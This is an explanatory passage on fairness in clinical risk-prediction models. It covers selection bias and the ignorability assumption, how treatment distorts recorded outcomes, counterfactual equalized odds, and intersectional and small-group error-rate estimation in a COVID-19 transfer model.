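Suppose severity is 1, 2 or 3, and the three levels are equally common within each of two groups in a town. Members of group 0 enter hospital at severity 2 or 3. Members of group 1 live further from the hospital and enter only at severity 3. Severity is unrelated to group in the town, but among admitted patients it averages 2.5 in group 0 and 3 in group 1.

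Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, show why this undermines the usual causal models. Most of these models assume that the background variables are independent of the attribute and that the attribute shares no causes with other variables. These assumptions imply that if the patients in group 1 had belonged to group 0, their records would have looked, on the whole, like those of the actual patients in group 0. Researchers normally rely on this property, called ignorability, only in randomised trials, where they assign participants to groups at random.

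In the hospital example, ignorability is false. Every admitted patient in group 1 would still have a severity of 3 in group 0, but a model that assumes ignorability matches them to patients whose average severity is 2.5. The paired penalty then pulls their predictions towards those for less ill patients. Fawkes and colleagues give a similar example of a law school applicant whose disability halves their study time. Someone who applies despite this is probably exceptional, but the model's counterfactual for them is an average applicant without the disability.

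Other counterfactual patients would not be in the data. For example, a member of group 0 with a severity of 2 would have stayed at home if they had belonged to group 1, so they would have no hospital record.

Fawkes and colleagues prove that a model of the usual kind can produce the right counterfactuals only if, for every possible record,

chance of admission in the patient's own group / that group's admission rate = chance of admission in the other group / the other group's admission rate.

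For a patient in group 0 with a severity of 3, the left side is 1 / (2/3) = 1.5 and the right side is 1 / (1/3) = 3, so the condition fails.

The proof assumes that ignorability holds in the general population. This is a reasonable approximation for sex at birth, which is close to random. Fawkes and colleagues do not extend the assumption to race, because a child's race is associated with the family's education, income and neighbourhood from birth. The usual models are therefore doubtful for race even before a hospital selects anyone.

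The condition also gives a test. Suppose a town has one hospital and equal numbers of men and women, but men are 44% of admitted patients, as in the Stanford cohort. The limit for men is 0.44 / 0.56 = 0.79. If men with some kind of record have more than a 79% chance of admission, no model of the usual kind has the right counterfactuals. Men with a record of a major stroke probably would. However, passing the test is not evidence that a model is correct.

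When the causal model is wrong in this way, a predictor that is exactly fair on the model's counterfactuals still satisfies demographic parity among the selected patients, but Fawkes and colleagues argue that this is its only guarantee. Path penalties are also affected, because the usual methods for separating direct from indirect effects also assume that the background variables are independent.

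Selecting patients by diagnosis can distort the results further. Several studies of people with heart conditions found lower death rates among patients with obesity. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is because obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so heart patients without obesity more often became ill from another cause, such as their genes, that may be more dangerous. Kashyap and colleagues' heart attack model could misjudge the effect of sex in the same way, because it covers only people with ischaemic heart disease.

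The most direct fix is to include people who might have entered hospital but did not, for instance by using all members of a health plan or a random sample of them. A hospital could also ask the narrower question of whether it would treat an admitted patient differently if her sex changed at the moment of admission. Fawkes and colleagues note that flipping only the sex attribute answers this question, since nothing that happened before admission should change.

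### Treatment and the second meaning of "counterfactual"

Treatment changes the outcome that a model learns to predict. van Geloven and colleagues describe a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Doctors who sent such patients home because of their low scores would have denied them that treatment. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a similar weakness. Its predicted risk can be low partly because similar patients started taking statins during follow-up.

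If hospitals treat one group earlier or more effectively, that group's recorded outcomes will make it look less ill than it is. The counterfactual outcome in a paired penalty has the same flaw, because changing a patient's race in the causal model may change her illness, her treatment or both, and the recorded outcome does not separate the two effects.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, judge a model against the outcomes people would have had without treatment. They also call this counterfactual fairness, although the counterfactual changes a person's treatment rather than their race or sex.

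| | Altered attribute | Outcome without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| What the counterfactual changes | The patient's race, sex or age, with its effects | Whether the patient receives the treatment |
| What the criterion compares | Predictions for two versions of one patient | Error rates in different groups |
| Whose counterfactual is missing | Everyone's | Only that of treated patients |
| Main assumption | A correct causal model of the attribute's effects | The data include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome |

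*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the second meaning in counterfactual equalized odds. This criterion requires false positive and false negative rates to each be equal across groups, and it counts anyone who would have had the event without treatment as a positive case.

Their example is a school that assigns tutors to students at risk of failing. Before the school has a model, 60% of minority students who need a tutor get one, compared with 40% of majority students. The model satisfies ordinary equalized odds, flagging 80% of students who failed and 10% of those who passed. But some students passed only because they had a tutor, and the model tends to miss students like them. The table gives the model's flagging rate among students who need a tutor, calculated from these settings.

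| Failures that a tutor prevents | Minority students flagged | Majority students flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 59% | 66% |
| All | 38% | 52% |

The better the tutoring works, the more unfair the model becomes. If tutors prevent half of failures and the school follows the model exactly, slightly fewer minority students who need a tutor get one than before. Coston and colleagues found the same problem in practice, where methods that equalised ordinary error rates sometimes widened the gap in error rates for untreated outcomes.

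Both teams also object to fairness criteria that alter the attribute. Coston and colleagues argue that these criteria require developers either to discard important information, such as a person's history, or to know the full causal model. A penalty lets developers keep that information, but they still need the causal model. Mishler and colleagues add that child welfare staff must respond to the danger a child is in, not to the risk the child would have faced if they had always been of another race.

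Evaluating a model against the outcomes patients would have had without treatment uses group averages, so it does not replace comparing a patient with a counterfactual version of the same patient. It also does not correct a biased label. If the outcome is cost, a model can have equal error rates across racial groups for the cost expected without treatment and still miss Black patients' illnesses.

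### Intersecting groups in a COVID-19 model

A model can treat women and Black patients fairly on average but still treat Black women unfairly. Pfohl and colleagues did not test such combinations. Combining their categories for race, gender and age would form 48 groups, giving each patient 47 counterfactual versions. If the three attributes were unrelated, the cohort would contain about 340 Black women under 30, of whom two or three would have died, so a generator could learn very little about deaths in this group.

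*An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* offers a way to measure unfairness across combined groups, using outcomes without treatment. It compares error rates for every pair of groups and summarises the differences in three ways:

- the average difference, which describes unfairness overall;
- the largest difference, which reveals a single badly served group;
- the variance of the differences, which shows how unevenly they are spread.

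If a model misses 10%, 12%, 14% and 40% of the cases in four groups, the average difference between pairs of groups is about 15 percentage points and the largest is 30.

The method estimates what would have happened without treatment by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. If ten patients have the same record and the hospital treated eight, each of the other two counts five times. This fails if doctors chose whom to treat using information missing from the record.

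The framework also defines a "u-value". The researchers shuffle the group labels among patients many times, which breaks any link between groups and errors. The u-value is the share of shuffles in which unfairness in the real data exceeds unfairness in the shuffled data by more than a chosen tolerance. A low u-value is evidence that unfairness is within the tolerance, so a hospital cannot pass the test just because it has too little data to detect a problem.

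The researchers applied these measures to a model that a health system in the US Midwest used during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its scores helped doctors decide whether to transfer patients to a hospital dedicated to the disease. The researchers evaluated the model on 3,519 adults, divided into six groups by two age bands and three racial categories. Transfer was the treatment, and the outcome was death or readmission within 30 days.

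The average and largest differences both exceeded the tolerance of 0.1, indicating unfairness. Most of it came from differences between older and younger patients, though error rates also varied by race within each age band. The variance was within the tolerance, but very uneven error rates could also pass this test, because a variance of 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

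The evaluation also used a different outcome from the one the model was built to predict. The health system had built the model to identify patients who would need intensive care or a ventilator, or would die. In the evaluation, a patient who left intensive care and recovered at home would count as a false alarm, although the model had correctly predicted severe illness. Some of the measured unfairness could therefore come from the change of outcome.

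### Estimates for very small groups

The six-group analysis combined Asian, American Indian and all other remaining patients in one category, which could hide large differences between them. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore developed a method that borrows information from the whole sample:

group's missed-case rate = overall missed-case rate × group's share of missed cases / group's share of all cases.

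If the model misses 20% of all cases, and a group accounts for 6% of the missed cases but 4% of all cases, the model misses 30% of that group's cases (20% × 6% / 4%). This formula is exact, and the improvement comes from estimating the two shares with models fitted to all patients' data. A second dataset can help estimate which patients are likely to belong to each group, even if it has no scores or outcomes.

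The method also assumes that patients with the same record have the same untreated risk whatever their group. Unequal access can make this false. In the diabetes example, 4% of undiagnosed patients in one group and 25% in the other had the disease. Wastvedt and colleagues report that their estimates held up in simulations that violated the assumption, but a hospital cannot tell whether its own records violate it more severely.

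They tested the method on 3,649 patients with COVID-19 from the same health system. The method made the estimate for Black patients much more precise, even though the model had missed only 11 observed cases among them. The 8,449 patients in the second dataset contributed almost nothing because the method gave them a weight of 0.004.

American Indian and Alaska Native patients made up 1.5% of the sample, or about 55 people. The earlier method could not calculate a confidence interval for this group and estimated that the model missed every case in it. The new method gave a more plausible estimate, but its interval ran from 0% to 100%. A useful estimate for this group would require records from many more patients, probably from several health systems.
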